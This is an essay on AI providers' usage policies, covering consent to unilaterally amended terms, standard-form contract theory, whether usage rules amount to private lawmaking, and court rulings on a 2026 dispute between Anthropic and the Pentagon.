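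Hillman and Rachlinski (2002), in *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age*, compare signing a form with unread terms to buying manufactured goods. A buyer knows almost nothing about the parts inside a machine and leaves the choice to the manufacturer, expecting them to be fit for their purpose. If she signs a form knowing that it contains terms she hasn't read, she leaves the drafting to the company in the same way.

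This seems to allow for amendments. Someone who lets a manufacturer choose the parts might well let it replace a faulty one later. But Llewellyn's limits would apply to amended terms too. If a customer chose an AI subscription because the provider advertised it for writing campaign letters, a later ban on campaign letters would eviscerate what she agreed to.

Randy Barnett, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks people distrust form contracts because they regard a contract as a promise, and it is hard to see how anyone could promise things they have never read. In *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002), he argues that the test is whether a person showed an intention to be legally bound. In one of his examples, a person tells a close friend to write down a request and seal it in an envelope. He can commit himself to doing whatever it says before he knows what the request is.

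Barnett accepts that judges may need to examine some terms in form contracts more closely than negotiated ones. In *Contract Is Not Promise; Contract Is Consent*, he adds that promises cannot explain most of the default rules courts use to fill gaps in contracts. Under these rules, the law already holds people to many terms that neither side thought about.

*What We Consent to When We Consent to Form Contracts* (Ching, 2024) describes wide disagreement among scholars about how much a customer's consent to a form contract covers. Some think it covers everything except the "radically unexpected", and others think it covers only what the parties specifically negotiated. Ching argues that customers consent to pay the market price.

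An amendment clause makes the envelope example less convincing, because the friend can now replace the letter as often as he likes. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, makes a similar point about terms that arrive inside a product's box. It describes a "gulf" between agreeing to terms that are available and agreeing to whatever the seller chooses to put in. Barnett could reply that notice lets customers read each new letter and refuse it by leaving. That is a good reply, but it works only if customers see the notice and can realistically leave.

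### Radin's objection

Margaret Jane Radin thinks consent of this kind is too weak to justify enforcing a contract. *Of Priors and Disconnects* (Radin, 2014), her reply to Michelle Boardman's review of her book *Boilerplate*, restates the argument. When a court enforces a contract, the state uses force against someone. The usual justification is that both sides voluntarily agreed to an exchange that benefits them. Radin thinks this justification fails for mass-market small print, and that nobody has yet found a better one. She calls "blanket assent" and the "duty to read" "epicycles and kluges", meaning patches that preserve a theory that no longer fits the facts.

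She objects to terms that fall far short of the ideal, such as clauses that customers never know exist or that take away every practical remedy. She does not require agreement to every clause, and she accepts that no real contract fits the ideal perfectly.

Boardman and Radin agree that people don't read the small print. Boardman thinks customers still agree to it, on the understanding that it "does not greatly deviate" from what they imagine is there. Radin replies that she knows of no research showing that customers generally have this understanding, and that someone would have to check it market by market. For AI, the answer probably varies by rule, since most people would expect a ban on writing malware but few would expect a ban on asking a chatbot to score something out of ten.

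Radin's argument is less effective against usage rules than against arbitration clauses. Providers enforce most usage rules by closing accounts, which they can do without the state's help, and a shop doesn't need a customer's consent to stop serving her. This reasoning is weaker when the customer has paid in advance.

In Boyack's view, choosing to deal with a company should imply agreement only to the terms the transaction needs. Terms that serve only to remove customers' ordinary legal rights, such as a new arbitration clause, would have no effect. A ban on malware would probably still bind customers, because it is part of what the provider is offering.

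### How many people read the terms

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, used browsing records to track 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Because the researchers observed behaviour directly, their result is more reliable than a survey's, but it covers one market and the browsing dates from 2007. The Behavioural Insights Team, in a report for the British government, found readership estimates for terms and privacy policies ranging from under 1% to roughly 20%.

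Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invented a social network called NameDrop and invited 543 undergraduates to join. Of these, 74% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. The policy would take about half an hour to read, but half of the students who opened it spent 14 seconds or less on it. All the students then had to go through the terms of service, where the researchers had hidden a clause requiring users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Of the students, 93% accepted these terms.

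In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the test with 500 people aged fifty or over. In the experiment, run in 2017, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". In a separate survey published in 2019, 65% of people over fifty said they read privacy policies.

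The participants believed they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had less reason to be careful than people joining a service they meant to use. The experiments also weaken the consent defence less than they seem to, because they show that people who click "I agree" often don't know what the terms say, which Llewellyn and Barnett never denied. Llewellyn would say that the kidney clause is indecent, so nobody consented to it.

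Making terms easier to find may not give people a real choice. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that displaying a software licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who did read it were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the licence was. They may not have understood it, or they may have wanted the software anyway.

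### What people learn about changes

These studies concern the terms people first accept. There is much less evidence about notices of later changes. Davidson and colleagues think users probably don't read updates to AI terms either, but they did not measure this.

Many companies don't promise to tell customers directly when their privacy policies change. According to *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022), 73% of privacy policies in 2021 mentioned future changes. Of these, only 22% promised a personal notice, which is about one in six of all policies. Another 37% promised a notice on the website, and 34% would announce the change in the policy itself, where only people already reading it would see the announcement. Among the policies that provided for notifying users, 12% offered them a new chance to opt in. Some companies may have done more than they promised.

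Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) reports that platforms often give minimal, last-minute or no direct notice of changes. The study is preliminary, and its main aim is to develop a way to classify notices.

A notice of a change could work better than a link to a contract, because it can be much shorter. Bakos and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle for shoppers was the effort of reading and understanding a licence, since opening one was very easy. If OpenAI had emailed the Ohio developer one sentence saying that she could no longer use ChatGPT to score the answers of a rival model, she could have read it in five seconds. With only a link to the whole usage policy, she would have had to find that sentence herself.

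Terms tend to move in the seller's favour, which matters to customers who trust companies to draft fairly. Between 2003 and 2010, sellers materially changed at least one term in 39% of 264 consumer software licences, and as many as fourteen in some. The average licence became more favourable to the seller and several hundred words longer, and stayed about as hard to read as a scientific journal article. Sellers made more use of terms that courts had become more willing to enforce. Many buyers presumably kept the licence that came with their copy, so the figures are better evidence of how companies revise terms than of what happened to existing customers.

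AI providers may change their terms for the innocent reason that they have learned from experience. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler, in *Learning in Standard-Form Contracts*, found that sellers were more likely to revise terms they could learn about from experience, and interviews with companies' lawyers supported this. AI providers do learn this way, for example when they discover a new kind of misuse. But a company can also use what it learns about its costs and risks to shift them onto its customers.

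### How easily can users leave?

In 1748, David Hume objected to some philosophers' argument that people consent to a government by remaining in the country. He compared it to saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would have to jump into the ocean to leave.

Most AI users can leave much more easily than the man on the ship. Someone who dislikes a new rule in ChatGPT can open a Claude or Gemini account within minutes, and often try it for free. She can also use several services at once, which makes it easier to leave any one of them. If she runs a downloaded model on her own computer, no amendment can stop it from working, although she needs suitable hardware and may get worse answers than from the best closed models.

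Leaving becomes harder the more people use a service. A long-time subscriber may have years of saved conversations and preferences, and connections to her email and calendar. She can export her old chats, but another provider's model may not be able to use them in the same way. A company that has built software on one model has to rewrite its instructions and retest everything when it switches, because the new model will behave differently.

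These costs let a provider make its terms somewhat worse without losing customers. Suppose switching would take a subscriber a weekend, which she values at $300, and a new rule makes her current service worth $10 a month less to her than its closest rival. She would need thirty months to recover the $300. She will probably stay, but her staying would not show that she approves of the rule.

Counting how many people switch chatbots would not settle whether those who stay have consented to a change in terms. Some people leave for a better model or a lower price and have no opinion about the usage policy. Others stay because they never heard about the change.

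Leaving also helps only if another provider offers different terms, which is often the case for conduct rules. Davidson and colleagues compared fifteen categories of restriction and found that OpenAI's terms covered thirteen, Google's ten, DeepSeek's eight and xAI's seven. DeepSeek and xAI had no specific rules about undermining democratic processes, so the Sacramento company might have taken its campaign letters to one of them. It would have had to read the rest of the terms first, since a broadly worded clause can prohibit something that no specific rule covers.

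Amendment clauses vary much less. In a study of thirteen providers quoted by Pandit and colleagues, Edwards and others asked whether competition would produce fairer terms or whether "a de facto cartel" would keep imposing the clauses that suited it best. Similar terms do not prove that companies are acting like a cartel, because, as Hillman and Rachlinski suggest, businesses in the same industry may settle on the same sensible way of dividing risks. Even so, a customer who wants a provider that cannot change its rules has very few options besides a model she can download.

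### Does competition improve terms that few people read?

The usual defence of standard terms is the informed minority hypothesis, which holds that careful shoppers keep terms fair for everyone by avoiding companies with bad ones. Judge Easterbrook relied on similar reasoning in *ProCD*, writing that competition among vendors, rather than judges revising contracts, protects consumers in a market economy.

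Careful shoppers can influence a seller's terms only if there are enough of them. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde, who developed the argument, gave an example in which a third of customers were informed. Bakos and colleagues (2009), in the working paper that preceded their article, found that only 0.1% or 0.2% of shoppers opened the licence. They estimated the cost to a seller of including one customer-friendly term, a promise of maintenance and support. Sellers would save money by leaving it out, even if every shopper who opened the licence then refused to buy. They thought this would probably still be true if such shoppers were ten or even a hundred times as common.

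This is strong evidence against the informed-minority argument in that market, but the researchers point out that a company might still offer fair terms to protect its reputation. Usage rules can also be easier to discover than the terms of a software licence. When a model refuses a request, the user learns of the restriction without reading anything, and she can see whether a rival's model does what she wants. Competition can therefore restrain rules that users run into during ordinary use, but it does much less to restrain an amendment clause, or a rule that doesn't affect them until the provider closes their account.

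### Complaining instead of leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two ways customers respond when a company gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing something, which he called voice. A company that loses customers knows it has a problem but may not know what it is. Complaints are more informative, but they take effort, and people who can leave easily may not bother. Loyalty can help by keeping dissatisfied customers around long enough to complain.

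Hirschman also saw that competition could fail if every company treats its customers badly in the same way. Each company loses some customers but gains others who are leaving its rivals, so its sales don't fall and it has no reason to improve. This could easily happen with amendment clauses, because ChatGPT might lose angry users to Claude while gaining angry users from Claude.

Organised complaints can achieve more. Unity Technologies makes software that developers use to build video games. In September 2023 it announced a "Runtime Fee" that would charge developers based on how many times people installed their games. Adel explains in *Adaptive Contracting and the Unilateral Modification Clause* that Unity relied on a clause letting it change its terms. Some developers had spent years on games under the old pricing, and the fee could have exceeded their revenue. At the highest rate, 20 cents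 an install, a cheap or free game with two million chargeable installs would have cost its developer $400,000.

Developers protested, and some mobile studios switched off Unity's advertising in their games. Within two weeks Unity had limited the fee to games made with future versions of its engine and capped it at 2.5% of a game's revenue. It cancelled the fee in September 2024.

Unity's reversal over a fee is surprising in light of *Consumer-Driven Changes to Online Form Contracts* (Taylor, 2011), a study of public campaigns against online terms. Taylor found that large companies were more likely to give in, especially over new or recently changed terms, but were unlikely to change terms that directly affected their revenue. In one of his cases, Facebook claimed in 2009 a continuing licence to content that users had removed. The new terms had been in place for weeks when a critical news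 story appeared, and Facebook withdrew the change within days.

Developers who used Unity had unusual advantages. They were professionals who already knew one another, and each could calculate what the fee would cost. They could build their next game on a different engine. The mobile studios also supplied Unity with advertising space, so they could reduce its income immediately without abandoning the games they had already made.

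Few chatbot users have that kind of influence unless a change affects a very large number of them on the same day, as the removal of GPT-4o did. One subscriber's $20 a month makes no difference to the provider. Even a widely unpopular change may last. Netflix gave customers months of warning before it restricted password sharing in 2023, went ahead despite their complaints, and gained subscribers.

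Developers who build products on AI models are more like Unity's developers. If a provider began charging them a share of their revenue, they would have good reason to organise. They would be less likely to unite over a ban on writing campaign letters, because most of them never wanted to write any.

### Which changes and which users consent can cover

Consent is most convincing for a casual user who sees a clear notice and can easily switch to another chatbot. If she keeps using the first one, she has accepted the new rule much as she accepts a shop's new opening hours. Blanket assent can also cover rules she would have expected, such as a ban on a newly discovered kind of fraud, even if she never reads the notice.

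The Ohio developer did not expect the rule against scoring and had not heard of it in November, so her use of ChatGPT that month was not consent to it. In December she knows about the rule, and she could do her scoring with a downloaded model instead if its licence allowed this. If she keeps using ChatGPT, OpenAI can fairly say that she has accepted the rule, although she might still think it is a bad one.

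The Sacramento company knew about the ban on campaign letters and stayed, but it had paid for a year and had no other model ready, so its staying is weak evidence that it agreed. Staying would have been much stronger evidence if the provider had offered a refund for the unused months and enough time to move to another model.

A customer's continued use is a weaker justification for a new arbitration clause or a lower limit on damages, even if she could easily leave. She has no dispute when the notice arrives and little reason to think about one, so the notice is unlikely to affect whether she stays. A provider that wants real consent to such a term should ask for it separately and let people who refuse remain customers.

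Consent justifies even less when the person affected did not choose the provider. An employee who uses the AI model her company bought can't leave without changing jobs, and any consent to the terms came from her employer. A voter whom a campaign profiles with an AI model has no account to close. If a provider has the right to decide whether campaigns may do that, that right must come from something other than the voter's consent.

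## Are usage rules a kind of lawmaking, and what else could justify them?

An AI provider writes general rules for millions of people and punishes those who break them, which looks a lot like lawmaking. Legal scholars compared standard contracts to legislation long before chatbots existed. If they were right, a provider may need to justify its usage policy the way a government must justify its laws. Otherwise, the policy is just a set of conditions a business puts on its own service.

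### Kessler and Slawson

In 1931, Karl Llewellyn, who later defended blanket assent, called standard forms "the exercise of unofficial government" (quoted in Horton 2013, *Boilerplate Symposium IV*). Friedrich Kessler, a legal scholar who had emigrated from Nazi Germany, turned the description into a warning in *Contracts of Adhesion* (1943). He accepted that standard forms reduce costs and that society can benefit from the savings. But he thought customers often couldn't find better terms elsewhere, because the seller had a monopoly or all its competitors used the same clauses. In those cases, he argued, freedom of contract allowed companies to "legislate in a substantially authoritarian manner" and to impose "a new feudal order of their own making".

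These phrases were unusually strong for an article about contracts. Joerges, in *Demos vs. Ethnos in Private Law* (1995), traces them to Kessler's experience of Germany, where courts had legalised cartels and the Weimar Republic had failed to reconcile concentrated industry with democracy before the Nazis took power. Joerges notes that later American commentators wondered why Kessler paid so little attention to customers' ignorance of terms, or to standard forms in competitive markets. Kessler's main concern was power, so his argument is most convincing where customers have no alternative.

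In *Standard Form Contracts and Democratic Control of Lawmaking Power* (1971), W. David Slawson made the broader claim that nearly all standard forms were private lawmaking. He estimated that they made up more than 99% of all contracts. His examples included a carmaker, which makes a vast amount of warranty law every day by attaching its terms to each car it sells.

Slawson compared companies to government agencies. An agency's unelected officials can make legitimate rules because the legislature has set a standard for them and a court can check whether they met it. A company's standard form has no such backing, and the contract can't justify the form's terms, because the company wrote them and the customer never agreed to the details. Slawson therefore thought that a company should have to justify its terms by standards it did not write, such as what its customers could reasonably expect,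 and that judges should decide whether it had.

The Iowa Supreme Court drew on Slawson in a case about a burglary at a fertilizer plant. The thief left tyre tracks outside, broke an interior door and took chemicals worth $9,582. But the insurance policy's small print covered a burglary only if it left visible marks on the outside of the building, and this one had not. The insurer's own agent was surprised when the company refused to pay. In *C & J Fertilizer, Inc. v. Allied Mutual Insurance Co* (1975), Justice Reynoldson wrote that people can accept public laws because their own representatives enact them. If courts enforced every clause of a standard form like this one, he argued, they would let "private lawmakers" control people's rights without their consent. The court sided with the plant's owner, who could not reasonably have expected the clause.

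### Comparing a usage policy with a law

Snyder, in *Private Lawmaking* (2003), tried to define when a private rule deserves to be called law. He placed rules on a scale from a country club's handbook to the federal statute book, based on how many people a rule governs, how generally it applies, and whether people can escape it. New York's diamond merchants have their own arbitrators and can shut a trader out of exchanges worldwide, but he thought them a weak example because they govern only a small group of members. He thought Visa and MasterCard a stronger one because the banks behind them make rules for millions of shops and cardholders. A shop that breaks the rules can be fined or lose the ability to take cards, which could ruin it.

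An AI usage policy is general in that each large provider applies much the same text to everyone, sometimes including people without an account. Providers make exceptions for some customers, but legislatures grant exemptions too. Woods (2024) adds in *The New Social Contracts* that technology companies now have contracts on a larger scale than any earlier business did. Meta, for instance, has a continuing contract with more than 80% of Americans.

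A provider's sanctions are milder than a government's. It can't imprison anyone, and its heaviest penalty is usually to close the account. This is an inconvenience for a casual user, but for a company whose product runs on the model, it may be as serious as losing the ability to take card payments is for a shop.

Snyder followed the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes in defining law as a rule that predicts what a court will do. If Henderson and Lemley are right to doubt that courts would enforce many usage rules, those rules are not law by this definition. An arbitration clause usually is law, because courts usually enforce it. The definition works less well for rules that providers enforce themselves, without going to court.

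The biggest difference between usage policies and law in a democracy is who interprets them. A legislature that dislikes how judges read a statute has to pass a new one, but an AI provider writes the rule, decides what it means and applies it to the user. When OpenAI calls new wording a clarification, for example, no independent body checks whether the old wording meant the same thing.

Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*, compared the early 2023 terms of 13 services that generated text, images, audio or video. Even services that relied on community moderators kept the final decision for themselves. Midjourney, an image generator, told its users, "We are not a democracy."

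Switching providers sometimes frees a user from a prohibition, but rarely from the amendment clause. Kessler's objection therefore applies better to the clause than to most of the prohibitions.

Margaret Jane Radin has another reason for comparing contracts to legislation. She argues that small print takes away rights a legislature has granted, and so replaces "the law of the state with the 'law' of the firm" (quoted in Stone 2025, *A Democratic Conception of Consumer Contracts*). Most usage rules don't do this, because no statute entitles anyone to have ChatGPT write, for example, a campaign letter. A ban on training competing models comes closer, since it restricts the use of text that copyright law probably leaves free.

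Terms about data can go further still, because they can change what the police may do to users, which a country club's rules can't do to its members. Woods cites research by the law professor Orin Kerr on police searches of cloud storage. In a range of cases, courts held that users had given up their constitutional protection against such searches by accepting the company's terms.

### The case for the provider's freedom

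A provider can reject the comparison with lawmaking altogether. Suppose a small company sells a homework assistant for children and forbids users to generate violent stories with it. Nobody would call the owner a legislator, because she built the product, pays for the computers and sets conditions on its use. OpenAI has far more customers, but it can't tax them or pursue them after they leave. If OpenAI prohibits campaign letters, the Sacramento company can still write them by hand or hire someone to do it.

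American constitutional law supports this view. Prager University, a nonprofit that makes short conservative videos, sued Google because YouTube had blocked ads on some of its videos and hidden others from viewers using Restricted Mode, a filter that schools and parents can turn on. The nonprofit argued that YouTube had become a public forum and had to respect the First Amendment. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment restrains the government, and that a private company does not become a state actor by hosting speech, however many people use its site. YouTube's public commitment to free expression did not change this. Both sides predicted disaster if they lost, but the judges left those predictions to policy debates.

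By the same reasoning, someone suspended by OpenAI over a lawful prompt has no First Amendment claim against it, and Anthropic does not take on a government's duties by calling a document a constitution. The First Amendment may even protect providers. Woods thinks it is hostile to almost any law that tells online companies which speech to allow. (Whether a provider may restrict what a government does with its model is a separate question, which the Pentagon dispute raised.)

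Forcing companies to serve people would also have drawbacks. If Congress required AI providers to permit every lawful use, they would have to help with legal but vicious harassment, and they could not prohibit a new kind of misuse until Congress acted. Products would become more alike, because a homework assistant could no longer have stricter rules than a general chatbot.

Prices might rise as well. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *Regulation Through Boilerplate*, argues that customers care how terms affect them, not who wrote them. Better terms usually cost the company money, and customers pay at least part of that cost. He worries especially that poorer customers would subsidise richer ones, who have more to lose and are better at using legal rights.

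Suppose a right to a hearing before suspension would add $2 a month to the price of an AI subscription. Of every 100 subscribers, 95 value the right at $1 a month and five, who run businesses on the model, value it at $50. The group as a whole would be better off with the right, because the five would gain $240 between them and the others would lose $95. Some of the 95 may also undervalue the right because they can't imagine being suspended by mistake. Ben-Shahar would point out that the 95 each lose $1 a month for the benefit of five people who could probably afford to pay for the right themselves. The effect on price is a good reason to calculate what a protection costs, but it doesn't show that customers are better off without it.

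Defenders of private rules can add that Slawson thought too highly of democratic lawmaking, since a law written by lobbyists may represent the public no better than a contract does. According to Horton, Slawson's criticism almost disappeared after economists and political scientists began to describe statutes as deals between politicians and interest groups. Snyder was more hopeful about private rules and thought they could gain much of their legitimacy from competition, as when people choose between the laws of different American states by moving.

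But ChatGPT's users have no vote on who runs OpenAI, whereas voters can remove politicians who make a bad deal. Snyder's argument also works only where rule-makers really compete, so it does little to justify amendment clauses.

The argument from ownership is strong but limited, since American law already restricts whom a business may turn away. Telephone companies have to carry lawful calls they dislike, and restaurants can't refuse customers because of their race. Current Affairs' *We Must End "Rule By Contract"* (2019) goes further and argues that private agreements always depend on public power. It cites a 1948 case in which the Supreme Court objected to judges using the state's power to enforce contracts that barred Black families from buying houses. This argument is less persuasive for AI usage rules, because a provider can close an account without a judge. The provider does rely on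 the state to protect its property, but so does every shop, and we don't usually ask shops to justify themselves as governments do.

Other parts of providers' terms also weaken the ownership argument. Every service that Edwards and colleagues studied made users liable if the output infringed copyright, and almost all gave users ownership of it. Edwards and colleagues suggest that providers were presenting themselves as "neutral intermediaries", like websites that merely host what other people post. But a chatbot's user supplies only the prompt, and the model produces the answer. It is awkward for a company to claim control over a service because it built it, and then disclaim what the service produces. A car rental firm can reasonably set rules and make drivers responsible for accidents, but it is still responsible if the brakes fail.

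Edwards and colleagues call their study a pilot, and providers have rewritten their terms many times since. The researchers thought that AI models probably fell outside the Digital Services Act and doubted a proposal to treat them as search engines, but the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine in 2026. Their objection that this approach leaves out image generators still seems right.

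The ownership argument justifies why a provider may refuse service. It doesn't explain why anyone should respect a usage rule as more than a condition of access, or why voters and other outsiders should accept the rule's effects on them. To justify that, a provider could appeal to the quality of its rules, the way it makes them, or the approval of a public body.

### Good results and expertise

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally justified if people do better by following its directives than by judging for themselves. On this view, swimmers should obey a lifeguard's flags even if they never consented to the lifeguard's authority, because the lifeguard knows the currents and the swimmers already have good reason to avoid drowning.

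AI providers have knowledge of this kind because they can see patterns of misuse across millions of conversations, while each user sees only her own. Stone makes a similar point about sellers in general. Because they deal with many customers on the same terms, they have good reason to study the terms carefully, and they know things about the transaction that judges and officials don't.

This would justify an emergency ban on using a model to make pathogens. It would also require the provider to drop rules that turned out to do no good, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its ban on lobbying. And the provider would have to earn its authority separately for each subject, because being right about malware gives it no special standing on election campaigns.

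Expertise is a poor guide when people disagree about what counts as a good result. Anthropic may know better than anyone how campaigns use Claude to profile voters, but it has no comparable expertise in how much persuasion a healthy democracy should allow. The provider also holds most of the evidence about its rules and profits from some of them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a rule prevents harm or just suits the provider.

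Stone argues that sellers should have a duty of good faith to set terms that are fair to consumers, and that courts and regulators should enforce it. She accepts that companies may write terms that customers never read, but objects when they use that position for their own advantage. This would be a demanding standard for AI providers, but in her account a seller's terms must fairly represent only the two sides of the contract, not the public at large. A voter whom a campaign profiles with Claude would therefore be left out.

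### Fair procedure and public reasons

People who disagree about which rules are good may still agree on a fair way to make and apply them. In *Digital Constitutionalism* (2018), the legal scholar Nicolas Suzor proposed judging online platforms by the values of the rule of law. Their rules should be public, reasonably stable and the same for everyone, and users should get a fair process before a platform punishes them. He examined the terms of 14 major social media platforms and found that they did badly by these standards, mainly because contract law lets companies reserve broad discretion and doesn't hold them to the standards of good government.

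The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that the reasons for decisions also need to be public. In his view, power must be legitimate and reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out that it is, which they can't do unless the people in charge explain their decisions. Lazar thinks they owe this explanation to the person affected and to the whole political community, which includes voters who have no contract with Anthropic.

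On this view, a provider should announce a new rule before applying it, judge earlier conduct by the earlier rule, and state honestly what has changed. OpenAI's deletion of its military ban would fail this test, because the changelog did not mention it. Anthropic did better when it gave its reasons for narrowing its lobbying ban. After the emergency ban on pathogen work, the provider could still publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help people evade the ban.

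Stable rules and honest reasons are worth having whether or not providers invite comments on a draft. Whether they should also invite comments depends on how well such procedures work, which is as much a practical question as a moral one.

But a company can follow an excellent procedure and still adopt a rule it had no right to make. If my neighbour published a parking code for our street, gave two months' notice and heard appeals, I would still be free to ignore it. Lazar recognises this problem by separating the question of who may exercise power from the question of how they exercise it. The reasons a company gives can also be a pretext. A provider that wants to hold back competitors can claim to be acting for safety, and readers may have no way to check.

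### Authorisation by a public body

A legislature could give providers limited authority to make usage rules, which would settle who may make them. This is close to what Slawson had in mind, since an agency's rules are legitimate partly because a statute permits them. Users would not have to agree individually, although Macneil would still have counted democratic approval as a form of collective consent by citizens.

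Governments could do this at several points. China requires generative AI services to register with the internet regulator and submit their terms before they open to the public. Edwards and colleagues, who counted 117 registered models by April 2024, suggest that such a system could also standardise terms and remove abusive ones. Woods prefers to have courts review terms afterwards. American courts can refuse to enforce contracts that violate public policy, and he would let state attorneys general bring such cases on behalf of everyone affected, because a single user has little reason to sue over harm to society. He calls this his "ugly, second-best solution", since he doesn't like judges second-guessing contracts but expects even less from Congress.

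The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes the most ambitious proposal in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). He considers Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles more transparent than most. But the company chose the principles, and reading them doesn't explain why the model answered a particular person as it did. Abiri wants ordinary citizens to deliberate on the principles and write them, so that the public could regard them as its own. Special AI courts would then decide cases, and developers would train their models on the decisions.

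If a public body had authorised a usage policy, the provider could change it only within the limits that body had set. A ban on helping people make pathogens would probably fall well within any mandate, and a statute could let providers act first and report later. A ban on all campaign letters might need new approval, because it restricts political speech. Abiri's courts would also help with the problem of clarifications, because they, rather than the provider, would decide what an unclear principle meant.

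A government could abuse the power to reject a provider's terms for its own benefit, for example by insisting that the provider's chatbot avoid criticising the ruling party. American courts would probably strike down many such demands under the First Amendment, but that protection would also limit well-meaning regulators.

Approval by public officials can be a formality, too. In Iowa the insurance commissioner had to approve policy forms, but Reynoldson held that this did not settle whether the burglary clause was fair. He quoted the legal scholar Robert Keeton, who had observed that most provisions officials approved were essentially the insurers' own drafts. AI regulators would have the same difficulty, because the companies know far more about their models than officials do.

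It is also unclear which public should decide. Claude has users in many countries, and a constitution written by Americans would have no democratic authority in Brazil. Each country could write its own, but a small country might have little influence over a foreign provider, which could stop offering the service there.

OpenAI would have trouble defending its rule against the Ohio developer's scoring on any of these grounds. It could argue that copies of its models might lack their safeguards, which is a serious concern about a large competitor but not about a hobby model for one household. Calling the new wording a clarification doesn't explain why the rule exists. No legislature has asked OpenAI to prevent people from building substitutes for ChatGPT, and California's law on non-compete agreements suggests some legislatures would object. OpenAI can still say it doesn't have to serve her.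 That may entitle it to close her account, but it gives her no reason to think she did anything wrong beyond, perhaps, breaking a contract.

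## May a company's usage rules limit what a government does?

The developer in Ohio has to accept OpenAI's rules or stop using ChatGPT, but the US military was a more powerful customer. In 2026 it demanded that Anthropic drop two of its rules. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut the company off from all federal work. Two courts have since disagreed about what the government was allowed to do.

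### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the Northern District of California, the federal trial court in San Francisco, Anthropic wrote a looser usage policy for military work than for the public. The military policy permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could select and attack targets by itself. For two years the Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

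That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". For three months, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with a senior official, Emil Michael. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might compromise government systems. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore treating Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

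Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, accusing the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the following morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

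### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, passed in 2018, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, so it covers more people and probably more kinds of conduct.

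On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled in the San Francisco case that the designation under the first statute was unlawful. She held that Congress had aimed the statute at covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company had shown that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it.

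She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Officials had raised the supply chain risk only after the negotiations reached the press. Her ruling also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the government conceded that no statute authorised the contractor ban. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

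Challenges under the 2018 statute go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, No. 26-1049, the court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had stopped it from performing government tasks more than once, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. The majority rejected the free speech claim. In its view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

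Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential term |
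| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it needed notice first | Yes, prompt notice and a chance to contest were enough |
| May the Pentagon refuse to buy on Anthropic's terms? | Yes | Yes |
| May it force Anthropic to change them? | Not decided | Not decided |

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes differed and Lin was judging much broader measures, but they also read the government's motives differently. Lin's account fits the events better, because it is hard to see why officials who feared sabotage would say they were close to signing a new contract with the suspected saboteur. The majority was more willing to defer to the military. In its view, "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

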